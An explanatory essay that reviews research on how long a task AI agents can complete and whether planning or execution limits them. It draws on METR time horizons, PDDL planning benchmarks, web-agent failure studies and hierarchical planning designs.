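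Even if time horizons were measured precisely, equal proportional increases would not represent equal improvements in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and estimated from the data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for an AI. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid rise in horizons through that range may reflect the choice of human time as the scale.

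### Does an agent have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's results looked like the pⁿ model with minutes in place of steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, or chance of failing, in each minute that a human would need for the task. Under this model, the 50% horizon works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

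Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon is always ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The table compares this prediction with METR's published figures, taken from tdo for o3 and GPT-5 and from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* for Opus 4.5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard is constant | 80% horizon from METR |
|---|---|---|---|
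| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

All three models fall short of the prediction, Opus 4.5 by a factor of more than three. The METR values are points on a fitted curve and have wide margins of error, but all three models do worse on short tasks than a half-life would imply.

Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts a reanalysis of METR's data that uses a Weibull distribution. This adds a parameter k, so that the chance of success at a task of length t becomes 0.5 raised to the power (t/h)^k. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, the hazard falls as a task goes on. The reanalysis found that k was below 1 for every AI model, around 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for the human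 professionals.

| Length of task | Constant hazard | k = 0.6 (typical AI model) | k = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A person and an AI model with the same 50% horizon would thus differ most on very long tasks, where the person would do much better. Ord expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like k because of the large gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. He was puzzled that its estimated k was close to those of the other models, and he suspects that there is too little data on any single model.

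The choice of curve matters most for work that has to be right nearly every time. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the one from METR's logistic curve, although the two curves fit the data about equally well. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Neither curve gives much guidance to an owner who can't tolerate one bad payment in a hundred.

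The hazard may fall because some tasks are much harder for the agent than others, rather than because the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Ord compares success on short and long tasks, and doesn't record when in a run the agent fails. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that difficulty does vary this way. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance of success on each task, six independent runs would all have ended the same way on only about 3% of them.

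Much of the failure therefore depends on the task rather than on random slips. A task may require something the model can't do, in which case retrying won't help. The model might lack planning ability, but it could equally lack knowledge of a particular programming tool.

### Tasks outside the test

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, since someone who knows a project well would often be much faster. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

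Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. He objects that the human times come from a small, unrepresentative sample of people and that the tasks are artificial. For the second objection, he relies largely on METR's own list of limitations. Few tasks require an agent to make good use of a limited resource, few punish mistakes, and none involves other autonomous agents. The tasks therefore mostly leave out conflicts between subgoals, such as those facing a shop that has $500 and needs $600 for stock and rent. Witkin's criticism is a good reason not to apply the horizon to a business, but it doesn't explain away the progress on the tasks themselves.

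In the November update, METR included work that calls for more judgement. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate on the company's own research work rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on this work was thus probably under four hours when the best model's horizon on METR's tests was about a working week. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI estimated the human times and its researchers know their own projects well. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79%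 of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

### Forecasts of longer tasks

Completing eight-hour tasks 80% of the time is a useful milestone because it means a model can usually finish a day's work. In August 2025, GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, a little over four doublings short of eight hours. A model would reach eight hours in early 2028 if the horizon doubled every seven months, or around January 2027 if it doubled every four. METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, although the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 was barely higher than GPT-5's.

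The milestone looks further away on OpenAI's research tasks. If success on four-to-eight-hour tasks keeps rising by 22 percentage points every seven months, it will reach 80% around the end of 2027. This is a crude extrapolation from two data points, and progress could easily speed up or slow down.

Some forecasters expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. A reader of tdo's post pointed out that one curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. METR's figure for Opus 4.5, added that December, was 27 minutes. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such forecasts also greatly overestimate what AI does in practice, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than they predict. According to Naam, influential forecasts predict that by 2027 AI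 systems will complete tasks that take people years. Yet even if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would take until about mid-2028 to grow from one working week in late 2026 to one working year.

### Why the trend can't single out planning

AI agents now finish much longer tasks than they did two years ago, which is evidence against the view that they can't manage long tasks at all. But a well-specified software task that takes a week still falls well short of running a shop for three months. The results also don't show whether the agents planned at several levels or chose one reasonable step after another.

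In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR attributes the gains mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. METR doesn't single out planning, but adapting to mistakes can include replanning, so planning may still have contributed. The harness may also matter. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. They list how to divide credit between the model and the harness as one of the field's main open problems.

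Under the pⁿ model, success rates alone can't establish whether planning is the bottleneck. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 300-step task 5% of the time. Better execution that cut its error rate from 1% to 0.11% would raise its success rate to 72%. The check that catches 90% of errors would have the same effect without any change in execution. A better planner that found a 30-step route to the same goal would raise the success rate to 74%, with the original error rate and no checks. METR's measure would improve by almost the same amount in all three cases.

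## Experiments that separate planning from execution

To test planning and execution separately, researchers have given models some tasks that mostly require finding a plan and others that only require carrying out a plan provided to the model. Other researchers have examined failed runs and recorded what went wrong in each.

### Tasks where a program checks the plan

Planning researchers write problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL description lists the objects, the starting state, the goal and the available actions, with preconditions and effects for each action, much as STRIPS did. In a delivery problem, for example, the action "drive" requires a road between two cities and changes the truck's location. The description is unambiguous, so a program can check a proposed plan step by step.

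Language models did badly on such problems until recently. A common test was PlanBench, which includes Blocksworld, the block-stacking task behind the Sussman anomaly. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, yet early models couldn't solve them reliably. When researchers replaced the names of actions and objects with random strings, some models solved nothing at all. Asking the models to reason step by step or training them further made little difference. In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published a paper whose title began "LLMs can't plan".

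*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses much harder problems. The researchers generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld problems have 477 blocks, and some need more than 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners, programs that search systematically for a plan, for up to 30 minutes per problem.

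| System | Problems solved, out of 360 | Problems solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model that the researchers added when they revised the study, solved slightly more problems than the best classical planner. The much older GPT-3.5 solved none. The view that language models can't plan at all is therefore out of date, at least for fully described problems.

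The random names test whether a model relies on the meaning of words such as "truck". With them, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of its 245 solutions. Gemini's written reasoning shows that in four of the eight domains it often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names, so it could have used what it had learned about that puzzle in training. But seven of the 14 lost solutions were in those four domains and seven were in the other four, so recognition probably doesn't explain most of its success.

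In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the well-known strategy of first putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. This is planning with a subgoal in the ordinary sense, and having all the blocks on the table avoids the conflict behind the Sussman anomaly. Each block moves at most twice, so the model hardly has to search. Russell thought machines lacked the ability to discover such subgoals, and Gemini may well have learned this one from text instead.

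The strategy is also wasteful because it takes apart towers that were already partly right. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and classical planners remain far ahead at it. Wasteful plans cost a business money, so the mug shop couldn't send all its stock back before every new order, even if that made the next delivery easier to arrange.

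The models' results also varied greatly between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner, where the same pattern of actions repeats, but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where the best classical planner solved 34. Rovers involves logistics and managing resources, so it is probably closer to restocking a shop than Spanner is.

Where a classical planner works, it runs on a single processor core and typically finishes in seconds, while the language models need large clusters of specialised chips. A harness could let the model write the PDDL description and call a classical planner to solve it, but for the shop, writing an accurate description would again be the hard part.

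These tests don't cleanly isolate planning, because the model has to write out every step itself. If its method is sound but it names the wrong block in step 700, the program rejects the whole plan. GPT-5 once produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps, so a long plan without errors is possible, but some of the failures may have been slips of this kind.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The same ambiguity caused a public argument in 2025 over the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

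The solution to the Tower of Hanoi is hierarchical. To move ten disks, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the nine on top of it. Moving nine disks breaks down in the same way, until each step is a single move. The procedure is short, but the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen.

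Researchers at Apple, led by Parshin Shojaee, found that models trained to reason at length failed once such puzzles got long enough, and concluded that these models gave only an "illusion of thinking". Sinha and colleagues disagree. They point out that the models followed the correct solution for many moves before going wrong, and argue that the models had the right plan but made a mistake carrying it out.

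A long run of correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi is hard to explain by luck. A player who never moves the same disk twice in a row has a real choice only on every second move, when the smallest disk can go to either of two pegs. Getting the first 100 moves right by chance therefore takes 50 correct guesses, which has a probability of about one in 10¹⁵. A model that does this must have some method for choosing its moves.

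Length alone can also make the success rate collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects an error, the pⁿ formula gives it a 77% chance of solving the puzzle with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Someone who saw only these results might think the model understood small towers but not large ones, although its method and its accuracy per move never changed.

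This defence of the models doesn't prove that they plan well. The Tower of Hanoi is so famous that a model may have read its solution many times, so long versions mostly test whether the model can apply a known recipe without slipping. Many people who know the recipe would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves, but that wouldn't prove they couldn't plan.

### Supplying every step of the plan

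To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that gives the model the plan and all the knowledge it needs. The knowledge is a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. The plan is a sequence of these words, which the model receives one per turn. Each turn, the model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. If "bread" is 42 and "chair" is −15, a model that receives "bread" and then "chair" should answer 42 and then 27.

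All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce the same result. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even when both could handle a single turn almost perfectly. Since the task required neither planning nor outside knowledge, size must have made the models more reliable at carrying out simple steps.

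However, the error rate rose during a run. The growing conversation might have made the task harder, or earlier mistakes in the conversation might have led to new ones. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the last recorded total, so an old error didn't automatically make the new answer wrong.

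Both explanations were partly right. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors. It fell further when the history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled 100 turns of correct history almost perfectly but still got worse when they saw mistakes. Errors may have this effect because language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

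The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that were trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that training with rewards for correct answers may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern. The models also worked out each turn without referring to their previous answers.

Other remedies were less convincing. Telling models to check their earlier totals helped some of them early on, but the checks took up space in the conversation and contained arithmetic errors. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked well, because this task depends only on the latest total. The mug shop's agent couldn't safely discard its history, since it might still owe a supplier money from last month.

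In a final test, the models received many words at once and could reason before giving the total. For each model, the researchers looked for the longest list it totaled correctly at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Steps in one reply at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning could not manage more than six steps. The researchers found a similar gap when they replaced the addition with multiplication of small matrices.

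Under the pⁿ formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,800 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's to about one in 1,900. If every tool call were as easy as adding a two-digit number, an agent with GPT-5's error rate would complete the shop's 9,000 calls without an error about 40% of the time. Real calls are harder, but the agent can also correct some of its mistakes.

The experiment confirms that a model can fail at a long task even with a perfect plan, and shows that reasoning before each answer can remove much of that weakness. But the models never had to refine a subgoal or make their own plan, so the experiment can't show whether a real agent would gain more from better planning or better execution.

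### Human plans on live websites

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) ran a more realistic version of this test in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, giving agents 104 tasks on live websites. In one task, the agent had to find the GameStop store nearest to a given postcode, get its address and opening hours, and set it as the home store.

A planner first writes a list of subgoals. An executor tries to achieve each one by clicking, typing, opening links or searching. A checker, itself a language model, decides whether the executor has succeeded. If a subgoal keeps failing, the planner can revise the plan once. The researchers compared human plans, model-written plans in ordinary language, and model-written plans in PDDL. The human plans started as lists of essential steps that experts had marked for each task. GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5, turned these lists into subgoals, which the researchers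 corrected by hand.

Even with the human plans, GPT-5-nano succeeded at only 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. The tasks were also short. A human plan had three subgoals on average, and GPT-5-nano took about seven actions to carry it out.

Compared with human plans, GPT-5-nano did worse with its own plans in ordinary language but only slightly worse with its own PDDL plans. In the toy model of a bottleneck, success is the product of p for planning and x for execution. Here x is about 0.36, and p must already be close to 1 with the PDDL plans, since human plans added little. Perfect planning would therefore barely help this agent, while perfect execution could nearly triple its success rate.

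The plans in ordinary language were too detailed. They left out only 4% of the human subgoals but split 30% into smaller steps. They averaged 5.5 subgoals, almost twice as many as the human plans, and 29% of their steps matched nothing in the human plan. One eight-step plan for finding a winter coat on clearance included selecting a clearance filter, which the shop might not have had. PDDL plans averaged 4.4 subgoals, and only 15% of their steps were unmatched. Having to write preconditions and effects may force the model to leave out guesses about buttons it hasn't been shown.

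A task on the website of Six Flags, a chain of amusement parks, shows how execution can fail even when the subgoal is sensible. The agent had to find the current deals at the Great Escape park, and one of its subgoals was to select that park. The executor searched Google, clicked on the deals page of a different park, and went to a page listing all the parks. There it tried and failed three times to choose Great Escape from a menu. The human plan also began by going to that park's page, so it wouldn't have helped with the menu.

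About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of the URLs it typed led to pages that didn't exist. In another task, an agent that should have filtered a list by the safety department clicked a button labelled "Safety" and landed on a page about the company's safety practices.

Aghzal and colleagues report that one round of replanning also substantially increased the number of subgoals the agent achieved and its overall success rate, especially for GPT-5-nano, though Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little. The revised plans worked better than the originals because the planner had seen how the website behaved, even though they were less similar to the human plans. Similarity to a human plan is therefore a poor measure of a plan's quality.

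This complicates the argument that planning isn't the bottleneck. The planner chooses a new subgoal when a menu won't respond, so good planning can compensate for a weak executor. But replanning also gives the agent more attempts, which may account for some of the gain. The researchers didn't compare replanning with letting the agent retry the old plan.

The exact rates are also uncertain. With 104 tasks, chance alone could shift a success rate of 36% by about nine percentage points either way. GPT-5-nano judged whether each task had succeeded, and its verdicts matched the researchers' in 43 of the 50 cases they checked by hand. The agents read a text description of each page instead of seeing it, so a better harness might have prevented some of the wrong clicks.

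### Sorting failed runs by cause

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They built HORIZON, a test that makes tasks longer in controlled steps and sorts the failures by type. They collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on over 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms.

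The researchers measure a task's length by the smallest number of actions that could complete it. An agent that takes 50 clicks to make a purchase that needs only eight is doing a short task badly. They lengthen tasks by adding necessary steps, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it, or by joining several tasks into one, such as finding a product review and looking up the cost of two orders.

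Success rates usually declined slowly at first and then collapsed, at a different task length in each domain. On the robot tasks, GPT-5's success rate was 93% at the shortest length, then 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew longer. Independent errors alone would explain the drop from 93% to 41% only if the second set of tasks had been nearly 12 times as long as the first.

The researchers then used a language model to sort the failures into seven types, which they divide into two groups.

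| Group | Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arises during the run | Environment | A pop-up appears while a page loads slowly, and the agent acts on the wrong page |
| | Instruction | The agent has to put a block in a bowl of a different colour, but picks a matching one |
| | Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished copying the data |
| | Accumulated errors | An early table leaves out a filter, and all later results depend on that table |
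| Comes from the agent's design | Memory limit | Figures the agent has read no longer fit in its context |
| | Forgetting | An instruction to buy only new goods is still in the context, but the agent buys a refurbished item |
| | False assumption | The agent invents a database column because most databases have one |

The first group accounts for 72.5% of failures and the second for 27.5%. Wang and colleagues name forgetting and planning errors, especially in breaking a goal into subgoals, as the main bottlenecks. They argue that stronger models alone won't solve these problems, and that agents need hierarchical planning, ways to check and repair a plan during a run, and better memory.

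The combined shares give this conclusion only limited support. The 72.5% includes three other types of error besides planning errors. Forgetting accounts for at most 27.5% of all failures, since that group also includes memory limits and false assumptions. The stronger part of the argument is that planning errors and forgetting both matter more as tasks get longer, because an early mistake in the plan affects everything after it and there is more to remember.

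The sorting is also uncertain. Two experts labelled the same 40 failed runs and agreed with a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If random labelling would produce agreement on a fifth of the runs, 0.61 means that the experts agreed on about 28 of the 40. The language model agreed better with one human annotator, with a kappa of 0.84, or about 35 of 40 on the same assumption. This suggests that the model learned to label much as that person did, but another expert might often choose a different label. Forty runs spread over four domains and seven types also leave very few examples of each.

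The robot tasks provide better evidence about planning than the labels do. The model received the positions of three coloured cubes and a list of four possible actions, such as moving an arm or closing its gripper. It then wrote a complete plan, which a simulator carried out. This is close to the other half of the test for a bottleneck, in which a reliable system executes the agent's own plan. Most plans for the longer tasks still failed. In one, the right arm picked up a cube and then tried to grasp a second without putting down the first.

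Here the planner was clearly at fault, but "planning" included more than choosing subgoals. The model had to specify the exact position and angle of the gripper for every movement, so either a wrong coordinate or a wrong subgoal would spoil the plan. It also received no information about what happened during the run, so it couldn't replan.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers define a planning error. When the mug shop's agent types 2,000 instead of 200, its subgoal is right but its action is wrong. Aghzal and colleagues would count this as a failure of low-level execution. Wang and colleagues could count it as a planning error, because their definition includes wrong individual actions even when the high-level plan is appropriate.

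Even with agreed definitions, one run can fit several failure types. In one of HORIZON's web tasks, an agent had to report the cost of a cancelled order. It found the figure, $365.42, but began browsing video games before reporting it and continued until it ran out of steps. The researchers list this run under accumulated errors but attribute a very similar run, involving the same cancelled order, to lost memory. Another reader could reasonably call both runs planning errors, because the agent did things in the wrong order.

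Sinha and colleagues found the same overlap when they searched other researchers' records of failed runs for signs of self-conditioning. They estimated that self-conditioning fitted about 20% of the failures on one agent test, 33% on another and 48% on a third. The original annotators had labelled some of these failures as inefficient plans. An agent that repeats a useless search because its record is full of useless searches may look like a bad planner, but the cause is the same self-conditioning that appeared in the adding task.

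The results also depend on the choice of tasks. For the web and operating-system tasks, Wang and colleagues started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time in a first run, then extended or combined them. This removes most tasks in which a single click or command is difficult, so the remaining failures are more likely to come from ordering the parts and remembering them. Aghzal and colleagues didn't filter their tasks this way, so theirs still included difficult menus and misleading buttons. Both groups could be right about their own tasks, since an agent may need a better executor on an awkward website and a better planner or memory when it has to combine several tasks that it can already do separately.

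Some failures may have little to do with planning or execution. In three of the operating-system runs that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent drops its task and counts the files in an unrelated system directory. The same mistake in separate tasks suggests a common cause in the harness, which a better planner wouldn't necessarily fix. Perhaps the agent confuses an example in its instructions with the real task.

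More fundamentally, labels are a poor way to find a bottleneck because they record where a run went wrong, not what would have saved it. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of making a good plan and, independently, a 10% chance of executing a plan without a fatal mistake. It will succeed at 1% of its tasks. Because planning comes first, an annotator who blames each failure on the earliest fatal mistake will blame planning for 90 of every 99 failures. Yet either perfect planning or perfect execution alone would raise the success rate to 10%.

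Long tasks make this problem worse, since an agent that gets past one mistake has many chances to make another. Planning errors also tend to happen early, as Wang and colleagues point out. That makes them more damaging, but it also makes researchers more likely to blame them for runs that would have failed later anyway. To find out how much these errors matter, researchers would have to correct the plan at the point of failure and let the run continue.

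All three studies also used models that are now old or small. The adding task included GPT-5, but its evidence on self-conditioning comes mostly from 2025 open models. The web study used cheap models from the same year, and HORIZON used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. The best models' time horizons have since grown many times longer, so newer models may make far fewer planning and execution errors, and one kind may have declined faster than the other.

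An easy test on the web tasks would be to have a person carry out the plans that GPT-5-nano wrote, following each subgoal without correcting it. If most attempts succeeded, execution would be the main constraint on that agent. If most failed, the PDDL plans would be worse than they appear, and the weak executor would have hidden the difference between them and the human plans.

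## Experiments that add levels of planning to language-model agents

If poor planning holds an agent back, adding levels of planning should help. Researchers test this by comparing hierarchical agents with flat ones, which choose one action after another without writing a separate plan.

Most of these tests are simulations. In ALFWorld, an agent does household chores, such as cleaning a cup and putting it in a cabinet, by typing commands and reading the results. In ScienceWorld, it does simple science experiments, such as melting a substance, and in WebArena-Lite it does tasks on simulated websites. Runs in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld usually take 15 to 40 actions, far fewer than running the mug shop for a quarter would take.

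### Three designs and what each one loses

A plan-first agent gives its planner the goal, the list of tools and any available information about the starting situation. The planner writes a list of subgoals, and the executor works through them. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes a version that also replans. The executor receives the current step and the earlier observations. After each step, a replanner reads the result and revises the remaining steps, until the agent finishes the plan or reaches a limit of 15 steps. The developers needed very precise instructions to stop the replanner from rewriting completed steps.

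The list of subgoals usually leaves out the reasons for them. Suppose the mug shop's planner writes "order 200 mugs" because a café has promised to buy most of them. If the café cancels, an executor that has only the list will still order 200 mugs. Without replanning, the planner is not informed of the cancellation.

An agent that plans one step at a time has no such gap. In the usual version, called ReAct, the model writes a short thought, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. Everything stays in one context, which keeps growing, and the model must reread it before every action. The agent's subgoals exist only in its thoughts, so after forty customer emails it may overlook an earlier decision to keep $200 for the rent.

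A manager can instead hand each subgoal to a subagent, which starts with a fresh context and returns a short report. This keeps the manager's context small, but either agent may leave out information the other needs. The manager may not tell the restocking subagent that the rent is due, and the subagent may report that it has ordered the mugs without mentioning that the supplier wants payment in advance. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends giving each part of a large task its own planner, so that the agent can rewrite one faulty plan and keep the others. This works well only if the parts don't compete for a resource, as restocking and rent compete for cash.

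### A full plan or one step at a time

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared two agents on questions that take several lookups to answer. One planned each lookup after seeing the previous result, which seems safer when an agent can't predict what its tools will return. The other wrote a full plan at the start and revised it only when necessary. The researchers varied how many lookups depended on one another, how many separate branches a question had, and how well the tools coped with imperfect inputs.

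Neither agent was consistently more accurate, and planning step by step gave no clear advantage even on the more complex questions. Chen and colleagues report that the agent with a full plan used a third to a half as many tokens as the other.

A lookup changes nothing in the world, so a bad plan for answering a question wastes only tokens. An order for 200 mugs spends money, so the shop agent has more reason to check each result before continuing. The researchers also think step-by-step planning may still be better in uncertain environments.

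### Untrained planners can make an agent worse

In *From Coarse to Fine*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write plans for five smaller models to carry out. They tested each model on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, which gave ten comparisons with ReAct on each benchmark. The plans raised the score in nine of the ten on ScienceWorld but lowered it in eight of the ten on ALFWorld.

Their own system, AdaPlan-H, trains the planner in two stages:

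1. GPT-4o reads a successful run of each training task and writes five plans for it, each with three levels of detail. Cutting off the lower levels yields 15 candidates in all. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, tries to carry out each candidate several times, and the planner learns to imitate the plan with the highest average reward and the fewest levels.
2. The planner then learns from pairs of better and worse plans, which differ in quality or in their number of levels.

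The trained planner sets the number of levels for each task. The table shows results on unfamiliar tasks, averaged over all five executors. The trained one-level plans come from an earlier method, MPO.

| Plan | ALFWorld, success rate | ScienceWorld, average reward out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 52.1% | 41.9 |
| Written by untrained GPT-4o | 44.5% | 45.1 |
| One level, trained planner | 71.3% | 52.1 |
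| Up to three levels, trained planner | 76.6% | 53.1 |

Most of the improvement appears with the first level of planning. Agents with a trained one-level plan score about 19 points higher on ALFWorld and 10 higher on ScienceWorld than agents with no plan, while further levels add only 5 and 1 points, respectively. The trained planners had also learned from successful runs of similar tasks, and the ReAct agents had not, so some of the gain may come from knowing how ALFWorld works rather than from planning.

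The way a planner learns can matter as much as its number of levels. In a second comparison, Tan and colleagues fixed the number of levels and used Llama-3.1-8B as the executor. Success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks rose from 24% with one level to 38% with two and 51% with three, but MPO's one-level plans achieved 52% with the same executor.

The upper levels seem to have some value of their own. When the executor received only the most detailed level, its ALFWorld success rate on unfamiliar tasks fell from 59% to 54%, although that level still contained a complete plan. ScienceWorld scores fell too. The broad steps may have helped the executor keep track of the overall goal.

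Plan-and-Act, a 2025 system for using websites, also relies on a trained planner. Lutfi Erdogan and colleagues added suitable plans to records of successful runs and trained the planner on them, separately from the executor. They reported a 57.6% success rate on WebArena-Lite. For comparison with their own method, Jung and Jung (2026), in *SGG-ReflAct*, built a version without a trained planner, in which the agent wrote its own plan on the first turn. Its results were much less impressive. With GPT-4o, it scored 81.3% on ALFWorld, where ReAct scored 80.6%, and 54.0% on ScienceWorld, where ReAct scored 59.2%.

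### Using the plan at every step

An executor can also ignore a good plan. Jung and Jung started with ReflAct, an agent that compares its situation with the final goal before each action. They added a planner that writes four subgoals at the start, and told the agent to compare its situation with its current subgoal. On ScienceWorld, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 25.6% to 33.6%.

They then tested the two changes separately. Showing the agent the plan while it still reflected on the final goal added only 1.9 points. Having it reflect on the current subgoal instead added the other 6.1 points. On the 211 test tasks, these gains amount to about 4 and 13 extra successes.

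The agent also made fewer impossible moves. Under ReflAct, the simulation rejected 14.5% of actions in the first third of a run and 71.4% in the last third. With subgoals, it rejected 49.7% in the last third.

The content of the plan also mattered. Some plans for melting a substance included a step to make it liquid but no step to heat it. That subgoal only repeats the goal, so the agent still has the whole problem to solve. When Jung and Jung instructed the planner to include the necessary operations, GPT-4o's success rate on tasks of this type rose by up to 16.7 points. The gain is partly due to added domain knowledge, because the instruction supplied a procedure the planner had left out.

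Too many subgoals can also hurt performance. Questions about animals' lifespans took only two actions, but the planner still wrote four subgoals, and the success rate was 53.3%, compared with 66.7% for ReflAct. Similarly, in *M-Plan* (2026), an agent that received hints only at selected steps succeeded more often than one that received guidance at every step, and took about 30% fewer steps.

In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) turned the plan into a checklist of subgoals for tasks on websites. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro reviews the run so far, marks which subgoals it has achieved and decides what to do next. This raised its success rate on WebArena-Lite by about 10 percentage points.

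The same researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, also trained a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, with extra reward for progress through a list of subgoals. Its success rate rose from 6.4% to 43.0%. Much of that rise probably comes from training in general, since an earlier trained agent, WebRL, had reached 38.4%.

The subgoals were useful signs of progress but not necessary steps. When an agent completed every subgoal, it achieved the final goal 79% of the time. About 40% of successful runs missed at least one subgoal, usually because the agent found another route.

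### Training one model to set and switch subgoals

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model to act as both planner and executor. Before each action, the model decides whether to keep its current subgoal or switch to a new one, then writes down the subgoal and the action. It learns without examples of good subgoals, through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it leads to a reward. The reward depends only on the outcome of the task.

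One reward at the end doesn't show which of thirty decisions helped. HiPER therefore also trains a critic, a network that predicts the eventual reward from any point in the run. The critic makes one prediction for moments when the agent is about to choose a subgoal, V_high, and another for moments when it is already pursuing one, V_low. Leaving out some weighting, the credit for a subgoal is:

reward during the subgoal + V_high at the next choice − V_high when the agent chose it

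Suppose the critic predicts a 50% chance of success before the agent chooses the subgoal "clean the cup", and 70% before it chooses its next subgoal. If the agent received no reward in between, the first subgoal's score is 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20.

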